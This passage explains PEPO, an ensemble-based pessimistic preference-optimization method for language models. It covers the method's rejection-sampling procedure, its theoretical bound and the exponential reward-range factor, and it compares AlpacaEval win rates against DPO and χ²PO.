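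Because the members learn from separate labels, their disagreement reflects how few labels a response has. Each member also uses a slightly shifted loss function, which in the theory works like adding two losses to a response's record. Suppose there are two members, and B wins two of two comparisons with C in one member's labels and one of two in the other's. B's estimates are then 0 and −1.10, so its minimum is −1.10. A wins 36 of 50 comparisons in one member's labels and 37 of 50 in the other's, so its minimum is 0.81 and it ranks above B.

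The system can sample responses in proportion to the minimum of the members' probabilities without normalizing that minimum over all possible responses, which is infeasible. It draws a response from one member and accepts it with a probability equal to the minimum divided by that member's own probability. Suppose one member gives A 40% of the time, B 50% and C 10%, while the other gives A 45%, B 15% and C 40%. The minima are 40%, 15% and 10%, which add up to 65%, so the system accepts 65% of its draws, and A makes up 40/65, or about 62%, of the accepted responses. When the members disagree strongly, the system may need many draws. A faster approximation applies the minimum to each token in turn.

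With a finite number of prompts and responses and $N$ comparisons, the gap between PEPO's policy and a comparison policy $\pi^*$ on the KL-regularized objective is, apart from logarithms, at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^*\,e^{R}\,|\mathcal X|\,|\mathcal A|^2}{N}}.$$

Here $R$ is the range of the reward, $|\mathcal X|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of prompts and possible responses, and $C^*$ is the coverage measure above, with the data distribution in place of the reference policy. Only the comparison policy needs good coverage. But language models have so many possible responses that the factor $|\mathcal A|^2$ makes the bound meaningless. The theorem also requires more members than the experiments used, such as 19 for one prompt with three answers and 95% confidence.

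In the experiments, PEPO used two or three members for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. All the policies trained on UltraFeedback, and AlpacaEval measured how often their responses beat the starting model's. DPO's win rate rose for a few epochs and then fell sharply, while PEPO's rose and levelled off. Stopping DPO when its loss on held-out data was lowest gave a worse policy than the best one seen during training.

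| Model | PEPO, token by token | $\chi^2$PO | DPO with supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

These are win rates at each method's best epoch, with standard errors of 1.2 to 1.6 points. The advantage is clear, but the setting favours PEPO because the responses did not come from the reference policy. The methods performed more similarly in a small synthetic test where the responses did come from that policy. Adding more members eventually lowered the win rates of the 7-billion-parameter models, since each member then learns from fewer labels.

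PEPO produces an ensemble of models, so the system has to run every member to generate a response. Developers also cannot easily use the combined policy as the starting point for further training.

### Labels needed when rewards vary widely

The factor $e^{R}$ in the PEPO bound comes from comparisons that one response almost always wins. Suppose two responses have rewards of 10 and 9, and annotators compare each with a poor response whose reward is 0. The response with reward 10 loses about 0.5 of every 10,000 comparisons and the one with reward 9 loses about 1.2, so telling them apart takes a huge number of labels. Comparing them directly takes about 20 labels, because the better one wins 73% of the time.

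Developers working offline can't collect the direct comparison if it is missing from the data, and researchers conjecture that the exponential factor is unavoidable in that setting. The factor is about 22,000 when rewards range over 10 points. An online system can choose a stronger opponent as the policy improves. SE-POPO, an online method from 2025, moves the exponential factor into terms of the bound that matter less as labels accumulate.
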